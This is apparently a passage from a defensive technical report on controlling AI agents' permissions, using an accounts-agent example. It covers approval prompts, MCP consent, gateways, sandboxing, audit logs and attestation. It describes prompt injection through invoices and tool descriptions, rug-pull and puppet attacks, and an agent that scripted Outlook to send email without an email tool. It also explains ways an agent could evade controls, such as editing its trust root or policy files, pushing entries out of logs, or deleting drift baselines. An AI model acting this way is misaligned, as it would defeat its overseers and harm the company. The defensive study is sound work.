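This address is outside the company. The agent can currently write only to accounts-team@example.com. Reports contain supplier names, invoice numbers and amounts. An accountant requested this on December 15 for the audit. The permission ends on March 1 with the rest of the manifest. If you refuse, the team will still get its report every morning.

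[Refuse]   [Refuse all outside addresses]   [Allow]
```

The bad version describes an edit to a file, so the approver can't tell who would receive the reports. Coding agents often ask questions like this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt displayed a command instead of its effect. A person who sees `python3 setup.py`, for example, can't tell what the script will do.

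The good version puts the address in the first line because many people read little else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about permission requests from AI assistants. A quarter of the survey respondents said they focused on the command or title. The paper also recommends distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach, so the good version has a second refusal button.

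Stating the current permission matters too. Palant (2017), in *revisiting permission prompt for firefox extensions*, describes an update that cut his extension's access from all websites to 193 Google domains. Firefox still told users they had to approve "new permissions", and they complained.

To describe a technical change in plain words, someone or something has to translate it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a translator that used a language model to sort tools into categories such as spending and deleting. In a simulation where users had banned a category, the translator failed to stop 14% of the tools in it and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The accounts agent's client can avoid such errors by inserting the exact address into a fixed sentence. A person has to write the line about what the reports contain,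 but only once.

### Incremental consent in MCP

MCP has its own way for a client to request more authority partway through a task. The revision of November 2025 added incremental consent, according to Model Context Protocol's list of changes. It relies on OAuth, in which a client holds a token that carries scopes, or named permissions such as `files:read`. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes the exchange:

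1. The client calls a tool with a token that lacks a necessary scope.
2. The server refuses with the error `insufficient_scope` and names the scope that the call needs.
3. The client asks the authorization server, which issues tokens, for a new token with more scopes. The authorization server asks the user to consent if necessary.
4. The client retries the call with the new token, giving up after a few attempts.

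This lets a client start with few permissions and request others only when a task needs them. The July 2026 revision, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), refines the exchange. A server should name all the scopes an operation needs at once, so that the user doesn't face a string of questions. The client then requests a union:

new request = scopes requested before ∪ scopes named in the refusal

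The union keeps the client from losing permissions it still needs, but a scope requested for a single task then stays in every later request. Short-lived tokens don't solve this if the client keeps requesting the growing set of scopes.

Incremental consent can't replace the manifest. It is optional, and servers that run on the user's own computer don't use it. The server determines which scopes it requires, and a scope such as `mail:send` wouldn't distinguish between emailing the auditor and emailing a stranger. The user who consents may also be the person who wanted the action. The accounts agent's client should therefore request only scopes that the manifest allows, and open a request for approval if the server requires any others.

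Client support has also been patchy. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* reports that the company tested the exchange with an example client from the official TypeScript kit and found it wasn't yet a solved problem. A user's bug report about the coding product Cursor, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, says the client displayed the error but made the user log out completely to grant the missing scope. A server may also require fresh proof that a person is present before a sensitive call, but WorkOS, which sells login software, notes that MCP has standardized only the request for wider scopes.

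### How carefully people answer

In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 42% of those in the laboratory didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions.

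These users wanted an app and were shown a list of technical labels before they could get it. A finance systems employee whose job is to answer one question would probably pay more attention, so we can infer little about the accounts agent from the 17%. The comprehension result is more relevant because an attentive approver may still misunderstand a vague label.

An extension update is closer to a changed manifest, because the user has already approved an earlier version. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes an update that asked for control over website settings, including camera and microphone access. He lost 50,000 users within days, compared with about 700 on an average day. Maddock thinks most of them had already stopped using the extension and the prompt reminded them to remove it, so people who refuse such a request may not have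 weighed the risk.

Coding agents ask for permission far more often. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from 93% in an earlier company article. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but that may be because the plans are poor rather than unsafe.

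Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced the text of one permission prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know that the study was about permission prompts. They also had less to lose than real users, because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it was promoting an automated alternative. Even so, a gap this large is hard to attribute entirely to the artificial setting.

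Developers also report approving requests without close review. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who reviewed code carefully. Neither sample represents all developers, and people may overstate their diligence.

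Yan's experiment is more relevant to ordinary office work. He had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an invented assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group had to decide whether to approve each action. Another answered only the questions that an automated reviewer forwarded to them. The last group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

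| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated reviewer asks about some | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Sets standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The group with standing rules saw fewer prompts than the first group but let more unrequested actions through. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. That rate is high partly because anyone who chose "never" didn't see those prompts. The actions were also mild, such as buying a $12 insurance policy, and some participants may have wanted them. Still, the experiment suggests that asking less often doesn't by itself make people more careful.

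### Who answers, and how often

Asking only about changes that widen permissions removes many questions, although it lets harmful wording changes through. Grouping the remaining questions saves more time but can hide a dangerous item among harmless ones, as Android's all-or-nothing permission list could. The approver should be able to refuse each item separately.

Accounts departments separate requests from approvals, so the person who enters a supplier's new bank details doesn't also approve the change. The same rule would keep the accountant from approving the auditor's address. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline. A separate approver doesn't share that deadline, but knows less about the task and may have a long queue of requests. Wu and colleagues, Salerno and colleagues, and Yan all studied people supervising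 their own agents, so their results don't show how much a separate approver helps.

Requiring two approvers makes sense for permissions that could allow lasting damage. UT Austin's lecture reserves dual approval for actions such as deleting data, and recommends one exact approval before an agent sends an email. The accounts agent would need one approver to add the auditor's address and two to add a payment tool. The second approval adds delay, and each approver may assume the other has checked the request.

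Refusing a request when nobody answers also causes delay. The lecture suggests an emergency route with stronger login checks and a review afterwards, and warns that an operator's absence must never count as approval. The company doesn't need an emergency route for an auditor who can wait until Monday.

### Budgets of pre-approved actions

The finance systems team could approve emailing 30 reports to the auditor in advance, rather than approving every email or allowing an unlimited number. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an experimental internet draft, describes how to enforce such a limit. A signed document states what the agent may do, how much of it and until when. In the draft's example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $2,500 within 24 hours.

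The signature doesn't track how many times a permission has been used, so every copy of the agent must also use the same ledger. Before emailing a report, the software reserves one unit in the ledger, and afterwards it records the unit as used. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the email was sent, the ledger still counts the unit as used. Otherwise, an agent could get uncounted retries by failing at the right moment.

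Delegation moves part of the budget instead of copying it. If the accounts agent gives its helper 10 of the 30 reports, it has 20 left. The total stays at 30, whereas separate daily limits could double it.

Schrock cautions that a signed budget doesn't show that a person reviewed any particular action. The draft has a setting that requires several key holders to take part, for example two of three, but this describes who holds the credential, not whether two people approved. A budget limits the damage from a mistaken approval, but an attacker who controls the agent can spend whatever remains. The company also has to keep the ledger running, because the agent can't safely send anything without it.

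### Letting an automated reviewer decide

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default in Claude Code for several plans. A fast filter first checks any action that simpler rules haven't already allowed. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it at length before deciding. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

In the experiment with paid testers, this reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. It did worse on real misbehavior in Anthropic's earlier tests, where it missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user's request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't authorize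 the agent to overwrite the project's history. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

A reviewer can also judge a command by its effects instead of its text. The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) runs each proposed command once in a copy of the workspace and shows the effects to a language model. It blocked only 1.0% of harmless commands whose text was identical to that of a dangerous command, whereas reviewers that relied on the text tended to block both. This method works for changes to files but not for actions such as sending an email, because the trial run would send the real email.

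An automated reviewer is useful as a first check on a manifest. It can reject a lookalike address or flag a request that goes further than the accountant's instruction. It shouldn't sign version 5, because whether the auditor should receive the reports depends on a contract and on what the company wants, and the reviewer may have no information about either.

### Protection or a way to shift blame

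One view is that approval prompts mainly shift blame from the product's maker to its user. The user clicks "Allow" on a command they can't interpret, and if it does damage, the log shows that they approved it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* supports the first part of this argument, finding that excessive, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. Telling users to be more careful doesn't seem to help much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though heavier use might explain some of it.

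The opposing view is that prompts work when they are rare and give people something to judge. Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands more often early in a session. Developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at unexpected requests.

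The evidence favors the critics on frequent prompts during a task. Making the prompts rarer won't be enough to fix this, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A manifest request, by contrast, might arrive once a month, name an exact address and go to someone who didn't ask for it. That combination should work better, but these studies didn't test it.

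Every few months, the company could easily test this by sending the finance systems team a false request to add the lookalike address `accounts-team@examp1e.com` and counting how often someone approves it.

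## Enforcing the manifest while the agent runs

A manifest restricts an agent only if software outside the model refuses any action the manifest doesn't list. The company could tell the accounts agent to obey its limits, but the agent might instead follow an instruction planted in an invoice. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes an internal test in which only written safety instructions restrained the agent. More than a quarter of the 45 adversarial prompts got it to break the rules. MCP has no built-in check on a call before the server runs it, so the operator has to add one.

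### One forbidden call and four places to stop it

Suppose the supplier server has added `update_supplier`, a tool the manifest doesn't list, and the accounts agent reads an invoice containing a hidden instruction to use that tool to change a supplier's bank account number.

The client is the first component that can stop the change. It can drop every unlisted tool before passing the definitions to the model, so the model never sees the definition of `update_supplier`. However, the hidden line can contain the tool's name and arguments, and the model may copy them into a call. The client therefore has to check the name again when the model proposes a call.

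The next place to enforce the manifest is a gateway, a program between the clients and the tool servers. It receives the agent's identifier, the tool's name and the arguments, and it can reject the call even if the client is misconfigured. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* warns that rules based on names fail if a tool appears under an unexpected one. A list of banned tools that includes `update_supplier` would let `edit_vendor` through, while an allowlist that includes neither would refuse both.

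A gateway can only check requests that pass through it. In *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, Ben Greenberg retells a story from a conference about an employee who wanted an agent to send an email. The company hadn't given the agent an email tool, so it wrote a script that sent the message through Outlook using the employee's own access. A gateway could not have blocked the email because the script made no MCP call.

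If the accounts agent could run scripts, it might likewise try to contact the supplier database directly. A container, a common kind of sandbox, would block the connection because the manifest doesn't list the database's address. But the container would allow connections to `suppliers.example.com`, which the manifest lists because `lookup_supplier` needs it, and it can't distinguish a request to read a record there from a request to change one.

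The supplier system itself is the last place to block the change. If the agent's credential only permits reading, the system will reject the change whether the request came from a tool, a script or a browser. Greenberg recommends choosing an action, such as sending email, listing every route the agent could use to perform it, and noting whose identity each route presents to the receiving service. The MCP route may use a limited identity created for the agent, but a script or a signed-in browser often uses the employee's. If the agent obtains the accountant's login, the supplier system will accept the change as if the accountant had requested it.

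| Enforcement point | What it sees | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Tool definitions and the model's proposed calls | Actions by other software on the computer |
| Gateway | MCP calls sent through it, with their arguments | Scripts, browsers and direct network requests |
| Container | The files, addresses and settings that a program uses | A harmful request to a permitted address |
| Receiving service | The credential and the request, by any route | A harmful request that the credential permits |

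Credentials need particular care because of the risk in the last row. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, described below, doesn't withdraw them between tasks. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* notes that an agent given an email token for one task still has it during the next. An attacker who takes over the agent then gets the token too. Microsoft suggests using short-lived credentials from a separate store.

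Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose an operating system in which a gateway holds all the keys and the agent never receives a credential it could copy. The agent's environment also has no interface for any kind of access the manifest omits, so if the manifest doesn't mention the network, the agent has no network functions to call. This would block many ways of bypassing the manifest, but the design hasn't been implemented, and existing software couldn't run inside it without changes.

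### How AgentBound confines a server

AgentBound combines the publisher's manifest with the details that the user approves at startup. For the supplier server, enforcement would work like this:

1. The server starts with no permissions. Its manifest lists outgoing network access and the reading of environment variables.
2. The client asks the user to approve one address, `suppliers.example.com`, and the one variable that holds the server's key. A publisher can write details that never change into the manifest in advance. Details that vary, such as a folder, need consent on each run.
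3. The software creates a separate Docker container for this server and sets only the approved variable inside it. If the server needed files, the software would attach the approved folder, either read-only or writable.
4. A start-up script installs the server's package from a public registry. It then looks up the numerical address of each permitted host, adds those addresses to the container's firewall and blocks all other traffic.
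5. The server runs as usual. Its code needs no changes.

The order in step 4 leaves a gap because any code that the package runs during installation can still use the open network. Numerical addresses are also imprecise, since unrelated websites can share one. So far, the software controls files, environment variables and network access in detail, but it could offer only all-or-nothing access to a camera or microphone.

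The tool servers run inside the containers, but the agent runs outside them. If the agent has a built-in way to run scripts, as in Greenberg's story, the operator has to confine the agent as well.

To measure how much the containers slow operations down, Bühler and colleagues read a file, wrote a file, read an environment variable and fetched a web page 1,000 times each. Confinement added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and 0.29 on a Linux machine. It also added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup, depending on the server and the machine, not counting installation. The accounts agent starts its servers once each morning, so nobody would notice the delay.

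### What AgentBound stopped

The researchers first wrote a server that tries to steal an SSH key, which can give access to other computers. Without a container, it read the key and sent it out. With only the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. With file access restricted too, it couldn't read the key.

They then tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections.

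| Type of attack | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious or flawed code in the server | 4 | 2 |
| Poisoned tool description | 2 | 0 |
| Rug pull | 1 | 0 |
| Instructions injected into the model's input | 1 | 2 |
| Puppet attack, in which one server's description misdirects another server's tool | 0 | 1 |
| Several types combined | In part | In part |

One of the attacks the firewall stopped came from a fake Google Maps server. The server's code assembled a different web address from a series of character codes, which a person skimming the code could easily miss. The firewall blocked the address without analyzing the code, because the address wasn't on its allowed list.

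The rug pull came from a weather tool whose description changed after its third use. The new description included an instruction to read a system configuration file and collect the keys in it. AgentBound didn't detect the change, but its file restrictions made the instruction useless. A container can therefore limit the damage when a client fails to compare hashes.

The five attacks that got through did not need access to any forbidden file or address. Two of them planted instructions that affected only the model. In the puppet attack, the clock tool redirected cryptocurrency transfers. A fourth attack exploited a flaw that let an attacker insert commands into a query to a database the server legitimately needed. The last exploited a flaw in a server's own logic.

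These results show that the barriers work when the permissions are right. The researchers wrote the manifests for ten of the servers by hand, and one tester approved the details at the start of each run. An ordinary user might approve a whole home folder just to dismiss a prompt. The barriers also depend on Docker and the Linux kernel, so an attacker who finds a flaw in either could get past them.

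### Microsoft's gateway

On April 2, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that enforces rules on agents' actions. It checks plugin signatures and includes a gateway for MCP traffic. Companies can install it now, although Microsoft described it in April as a public preview whose features might change.

Microsoft's draft specification for the gateway sets out these checks for each call:

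1. If the tool is on the denied list, refuse.
2. If the allowed list has any entries and the tool isn't among them, refuse.
3. If the operator has marked the tool as sensitive, ask for approval. Refuse if there is no way to ask.
4. If the agent has used up its allowance of calls, refuse.
5. Otherwise, allow the call.

`update_supplier` fails at step 2 because it is not one of the accounts agent's three tools on the allowed list. But the lists contain only names, so a report addressed to a stranger would pass unless the operator has marked `send_report` as sensitive or written a separate policy rule about its recipient.

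In step 2, an empty allowed list permits every tool, whereas in Singla's draft an empty list permits nothing. If a program failed to copy the tools from the manifest into the gateway's settings, the accounts agent could call any tool the servers offer.

Every decision produces an audit entry. For the forbidden call, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "timestamp": 1796630520.0,
  "agent_id": "accounts-agent-7d20be41",
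  "tool_name": "update_supplier",
  "parameters": { "supplier_id": "SUP-40817", "bank_account": "..." },
  "allowed": false,
  "reason": "tool 'update_supplier' is not in the allowed list",
  "approval_status": null
}
```

The gateway also keeps a fingerprint of each tool, made up of a hash of its description and a hash of its input schema. If either changes, the gateway raises a critical alert and updates the fingerprint's version. The specification leaves open whether the new hashes replace the old ones. If they do, a changed tool would trigger one alert and then pass every later check.

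A separate drift detector compares a server's full tool list with a saved baseline. As with parameters, it treats removals as more serious than additions, so a new `update_supplier` tool would trigger only a warning, while a missing `lookup_supplier` would trigger a critical alert. If the detector has no baseline, or the comparison fails, it saves the current list as the new baseline and reports no change. An attacker who deleted the baseline could therefore get the detector to accept altered tools as normal.

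Neither kind of alert is one of the five checks on a call, so an operator who wants a changed tool suspended has to make the alert trigger a refusal.

Checking a rule takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, according to Microsoft's list of limitations. Messages between agents on different machines take 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly because of signature checks and network delays. Organizational issues may be a bigger problem than these delays. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, advises companies to decide who owns the policy files, and expects most teams to spend more on settling that question than on the enforcement software.

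### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

The Copilot flaw showed what happens when an agent can edit its own permission settings. Enforcement for the accounts agent depends on the manifest, the trust root and any policy file the gateway derives from the manifest, but the signature protects only the manifest. If the agent could add its own public key to the trust root, it could sign a manifest granting itself any permissions, and the client would find the signature valid. If it could edit the gateway's policy file, it could change its permissions without changing the manifest.

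The agent's user account should therefore have no write access to any of these files, and the enforcing software should run under a different account or on a different machine. A May post by Microsoft (2026) describes a setup in which the toolkit's policy checks and audit log run in the same process as the agent. This is easy to install, but malicious code that took control of the process might be able to switch off the checks. Microsoft recommends adding containers and network restrictions underneath.

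Zhao and colleagues assume that manifests and policies come from a trusted management system. In their design, an agent may help write a new skill, but only in a separate development environment. The skill must then pass code analysis and a set of tests, and someone must sign and register it before a running agent can use it.

The signing key needs the same separation, for example by being kept on a hardware device that only the finance systems team can use. Protecting the key isn't enough if a service signs whatever it receives, because the agent could submit a manifest it wrote itself.

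The client and gateway must also refuse calls when the manifest is missing or unreadable. Microsoft's toolkit refuses an action if an error occurs while it evaluates a rule. But if nobody has loaded any policies, it allows everything, and the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". Its strict mode fixes this by requiring an explicit rule for every permitted action, and a sample policy that Microsoft (2026) published in May also refuses by default.

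The company can test all this in an afternoon. On a test copy of the system, someone deletes the manifest, then restores it and changes one character, then empties the list of tools, and finally stops the gateway. After each step, they try to call `update_supplier` through the client and from a script, and every attempt should fail.

### Logs that reveal tampering

If an agent does get past a control, the company needs a record that the agent can't quietly rewrite. A common method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before it:

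hᵢ = SHA-256(contents of entry i, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changed Tuesday's refusal to an approval, the entry's hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* uses this method, but its first version leaves some fields out of the hash, including the approver's identity and the version of the policy. Someone could therefore replace the approver's name without changing the hash. Microsoft plans to hash these fields in version 1.1.

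A hash chain also can't stop someone who controls the whole log from changing an entry and recalculating every hash after it. Deleting the most recent entries leaves a valid chain too. The usual defense is to send the latest hash regularly to a system that the agent can't write to. Microsoft's specification allows for this, but the current software doesn't do it. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft standard for agent logs, adds optional signatures, so a forger would also need the signing key.

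Log entries can go missing without any forgery. Microsoft's software queues up to 1,024 events for export and drops the oldest when the queue is full, so that logging never delays a decision. An agent that made enough harmless calls in quick succession might push out the record of a harmful one. Refusing calls until the log catches up would be safer for the accounts agent, since a late report would do little harm.

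Microsoft also warns on its limitations page that the log records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. To find out who received a report, the company has to check the mail server's records. Because the gateway's entries include each call's full arguments, the log may contain bank details and needs protection from unauthorized reading as well as tampering. Sharif's format stores hashes of inputs and outputs to reduce this problem.

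### Warning instead of blocking

Many companies first run controls in an advisory mode, which reports a forbidden action but lets it go ahead. Microsoft's toolkit has several versions of this. A rule can produce the outcome "warn", the gateway can log a suspicious response without blocking it, and a permissive mode allows all actions by default.

One reason is that a new manifest may be incomplete. If the accounts agent needs an extra folder at the end of each month and the manifest omits it, enforcement will break the report on the day people most want it. An advisory period reveals the missing permission without stopping the work.

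False alarms are another reason. Microsoft's gateway scans tools' responses for personal data, which under its specification includes email addresses, and by default it blocks any response it flags. Most invoices contain an email address, so the default could stop the accounts agent at its first invoice. The operator would have to set the gateway to log these findings or remove the addresses instead. Microsoft's *Governing MCP tool calls in .NET with the Agent Governance Toolkit* tells developers to choose the risk score at which they reject a tool based on how many false alarms they can accept.

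An advisory mode warns about an action without blocking it, so the harm can happen before anyone responds. If `update_supplier` goes through with a warning on Friday evening, the company may pay the attacker before anyone reads the log on Monday. A warning is more useful for actions that someone can undo, such as changing a draft.

It makes sense to treat exact rules differently from guesses. A tool is either on the manifest's list or it isn't, so if a call is wrongly blocked, someone can correct the mistake in the manifest. A scanner that looks for suspicious text will keep making mistakes however carefully the operator adjusts it. The company could therefore enforce the accounts agent's list from the first day of real work and let the scanners only warn.

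A trial on copied data, covering one month-end, should reveal most of the missing permissions before then. The trial needs a fixed end date, because Microsoft's threat model lists permissive mode in production as one way agents end up running without effective controls.

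## Re-attestation: checking that a running agent still matches its manifest

Suppose the finance systems team approves version 5 of the accounts agent's manifest on December 15. The next day, someone restarts the agent with an old settings file, or the company that hosts its model replaces that model with a cheaper one. The manifest's signature is still valid, but the running agent no longer matches what the team approved.

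Attestation is signed evidence that another party can use to verify what a system is running. Re-attestation repeats the attestation after a set time or a change, and the agent gets no access until it passes. This only tests whether the agent still matches what someone approved, so software can do it many times a day. Re-approval is a decision, usually made by a person, about whether the agent may have a capability.

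An ordinary login can't replace this check, because an agent can present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model (*Who Governs the Machine?*, 2026).

### Three parties and a fresh challenge

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, divide the work among three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares the evidence with approved reference values and signs a result. The relying party uses that result to decide whether to grant access. For the accounts agent, the attester is the computer it runs on, the verifier is a service that the finance systems team operates, and the relying party is the supplier system. One check could go like this:

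1. The agent asks the verifier for a result that it can show to the supplier system.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
3. A measuring program on the agent's computer hashes the agent's software, settings and tool list, then signs the hashes together with the nonce.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, compares the hashes with the approved ones and signs a result that lasts ten minutes.
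5. The agent presents the result to the supplier system, which then answers its requests.

The supplier system needs to trust only the verifier and doesn't have to process evidence from every make of computer. The measuring program has to be out of the agent's reach, or a compromised agent could report old hashes. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) uses the phrase "the witness is also the suspect" to describe the problem with such self-reports.

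Without the nonce, an attacker could record good evidence, alter the agent and keep sending the old evidence. Sokolov tested this attack on an emulated TPM, a security chip that stores measurements of what a computer loads and signs them on request. The verifier accepted fresh, correct evidence and rejected the same evidence when Sokolov replayed it under a new nonce. It also flagged a changed model measurement. Because the chip was emulated and the "model" was a stand-in value, the experiment shows that the protocol works but not how well real hardware resists attack.

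A nonce shows that the evidence was signed recently, but the measurements may be older. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a computer may save values at startup and sign them much later. If the accounts agent starts on Monday and someone installs a skill on Tuesday, Wednesday's evidence could contain a fresh nonce and Monday's hashes. The measuring program should therefore hash the tool list again for every challenge.

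The evidence must also come from the machine at the other end of the connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that attestation by itself establishes the properties of an environment, and that something else must tie those properties to the endpoint that receives the data. Otherwise, an altered agent might forward the challenge to an unaltered copy and pass off the copy's answer as its own.

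### What to measure and when

| Part of the agent | What to measure | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Hash of the agent's software and the client | After a restart or software update |
| Configuration | Hashes of the system prompt, manifest and policy files | After a restart, and on a timer |
| Tool set | Hash of the tool definitions the client holds | When a tool appears or changes, and before each call |
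| Model version | Hash of the model's files, or a comparison of its answers | After a model update, and on a timer |

The timer matters because the other triggers depend on someone or something reporting the change. A model provider, for example, might switch versions without announcing it.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured how much such checks add. They simulated organizations whose agents handle student records and ran most attacks 75 times across five models. Before an agent's model ran, software compared the model, one tool and a hash of the system prompt with approved values.

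| Attack | Stopped without attestation | Stopped with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replace a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Rewrite the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

Without attestation, an attack failed only when the model refused a harmful request. Substituting a different model involves no harmful request, so the substitute in these tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the job it was given. Attestation made no difference to attacks that hid instructions in data, because every part of the agent was still the approved one. Those attacks failed about half the time with or without it.

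All of the system's checks together took about 174 microseconds per request, so delay is no obstacle. The checks were fairly shallow, though. The software identified the tool by its module and function name, so altered code under the same names would presumably pass. It checked an agent once, when a request entered the group of organizations, and didn't check the agents that the request reached later. In the version that Nguyen and Husain released for general use, the agent's own host produces the report, and they acknowledge that a compromised host could falsify it.

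*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes measuring behavior as well. Its system, AEGIS, attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorized job. This could expose an agent that misbehaves even though its components haven't changed.

### Certificates tied to the tool list

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a capability-bound certificate. It ties an agent's public key to a named model and to a hash of everything the agent can use:

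H = SHA-256(canonical list of tools, with their versions, code hashes and permissions)

When the agent requests a credential, the verifier recomputes H from the agent's current tools and denies access if the result differs from the H in the certificate. The verifier also checks that the signatures trace back to a trusted root, that the agent is cleared for that credential, and that nobody has revoked the certificate.

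Suppose an accountant installs a plugin that gives the accounts agent a `web_browser` tool.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | `read_invoice`, `lookup_supplier`, `send_report` | The same three and `web_browser` |
| H in the certificate | `5c1e...` | `5c1e...` |
| H that the verifier computes | `5c1e...` | `b93a...` |
| Request for the supplier system's credential | Allowed | Denied |

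The agent loses access on Tuesday even if it is only looking up a supplier and has never opened the browser. It gets access back when someone removes the browser or approves it and issues a new certificate. A client that enforces an allowlist would block the browser and let the other tools keep working. Zhou's rule is stricter, but it also works when the client itself has failed, because whoever holds the credential refuses access.

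The verifier must get the tool list from a reliable source. Zhou's algorithm takes the list as an input, so a compromised agent that supplied its own list could leave out the browser. The company could have the measuring program supply the list instead.

Every legitimate update also requires a new certificate. Zhou estimates that ten tools updated weekly would need about 520 certificate operations a year. To reduce the work, he suggests certificates that accept a range of versions, or short-lived ones that renew automatically. A version range allows updates that nobody has approved, and a renewal service that signed whatever tools it found would also approve the browser.

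#### Tests and timings

The basic check took 97 microseconds on an Apple M2 chip. A second version, which lets an agent prove that it has a valid certificate and certain tools without revealing its other tools, took 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long. That privacy might matter when agents from rival companies work together, but the accounts agent deals only with its own company's systems, so the basic version is enough.

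Zhou also tested the system on a five-agent research assistant that made real calls to Claude. It detected all seven attacks he staged, raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs, and added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute. However, a comparison of hashes, names or signatures was bound to catch six of the seven attacks. In one, the certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 while the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5. Nine further scenarios were automated tests of the code's logic. These results show that the software works as Zhou designed it. He works for Genupixel Technology and devised both the system and the attacks, so an independent test would be more convincing.

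The certificate can't detect code changes in closed-source tools, because the hash covers only their public description (the name, version and input schema). For open-source tools, it covers the source code. If an outside vendor runs `lookup_supplier`, the vendor could change the code behind the tool and H would stay the same, as in the wallpaper example that ETDI would miss.

### Which model produced the answer

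Naming a model in a certificate doesn't prove that the model ran. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published model. A host can save money by serving a smaller or compressed version that still produces plausible text.

Zhou offers two main ways to check that an agent is still running the model its manifest declares. Secure hardware can attest to the model it loaded. Where that isn't available, a verifier can replay recorded inputs through the declared model and compare its answers with the ones the agent gave.

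Replay is difficult because a model that hasn't changed can still give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and produced 80 different answers.

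Their own method allows for this. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible token, adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. A verifier with a trusted copy of the model and the same random seed can work out which token the model should have picked. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. When a token doesn't match, the verifier measures how far the provider's token scored below its own top choice. Rounding produces small gaps, while a different model produces larger ones. With 300 tokens of output, the method ranked a heavily compressed model as more suspicious than an honest one over 99.9% of the time.

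The method needs the model's weights, so a customer can use it only with open-weight models. Zhou's replay check compares only the text of the answers, so it also works with closed models as long as the provider still offers the same version. Its simplest score is the share of positions at which two answers have the same character. Zhou tested nine models by giving each the same prompts repeatedly at temperature zero, the setting at which answers should vary least.

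| Model | Average match with its own earlier answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
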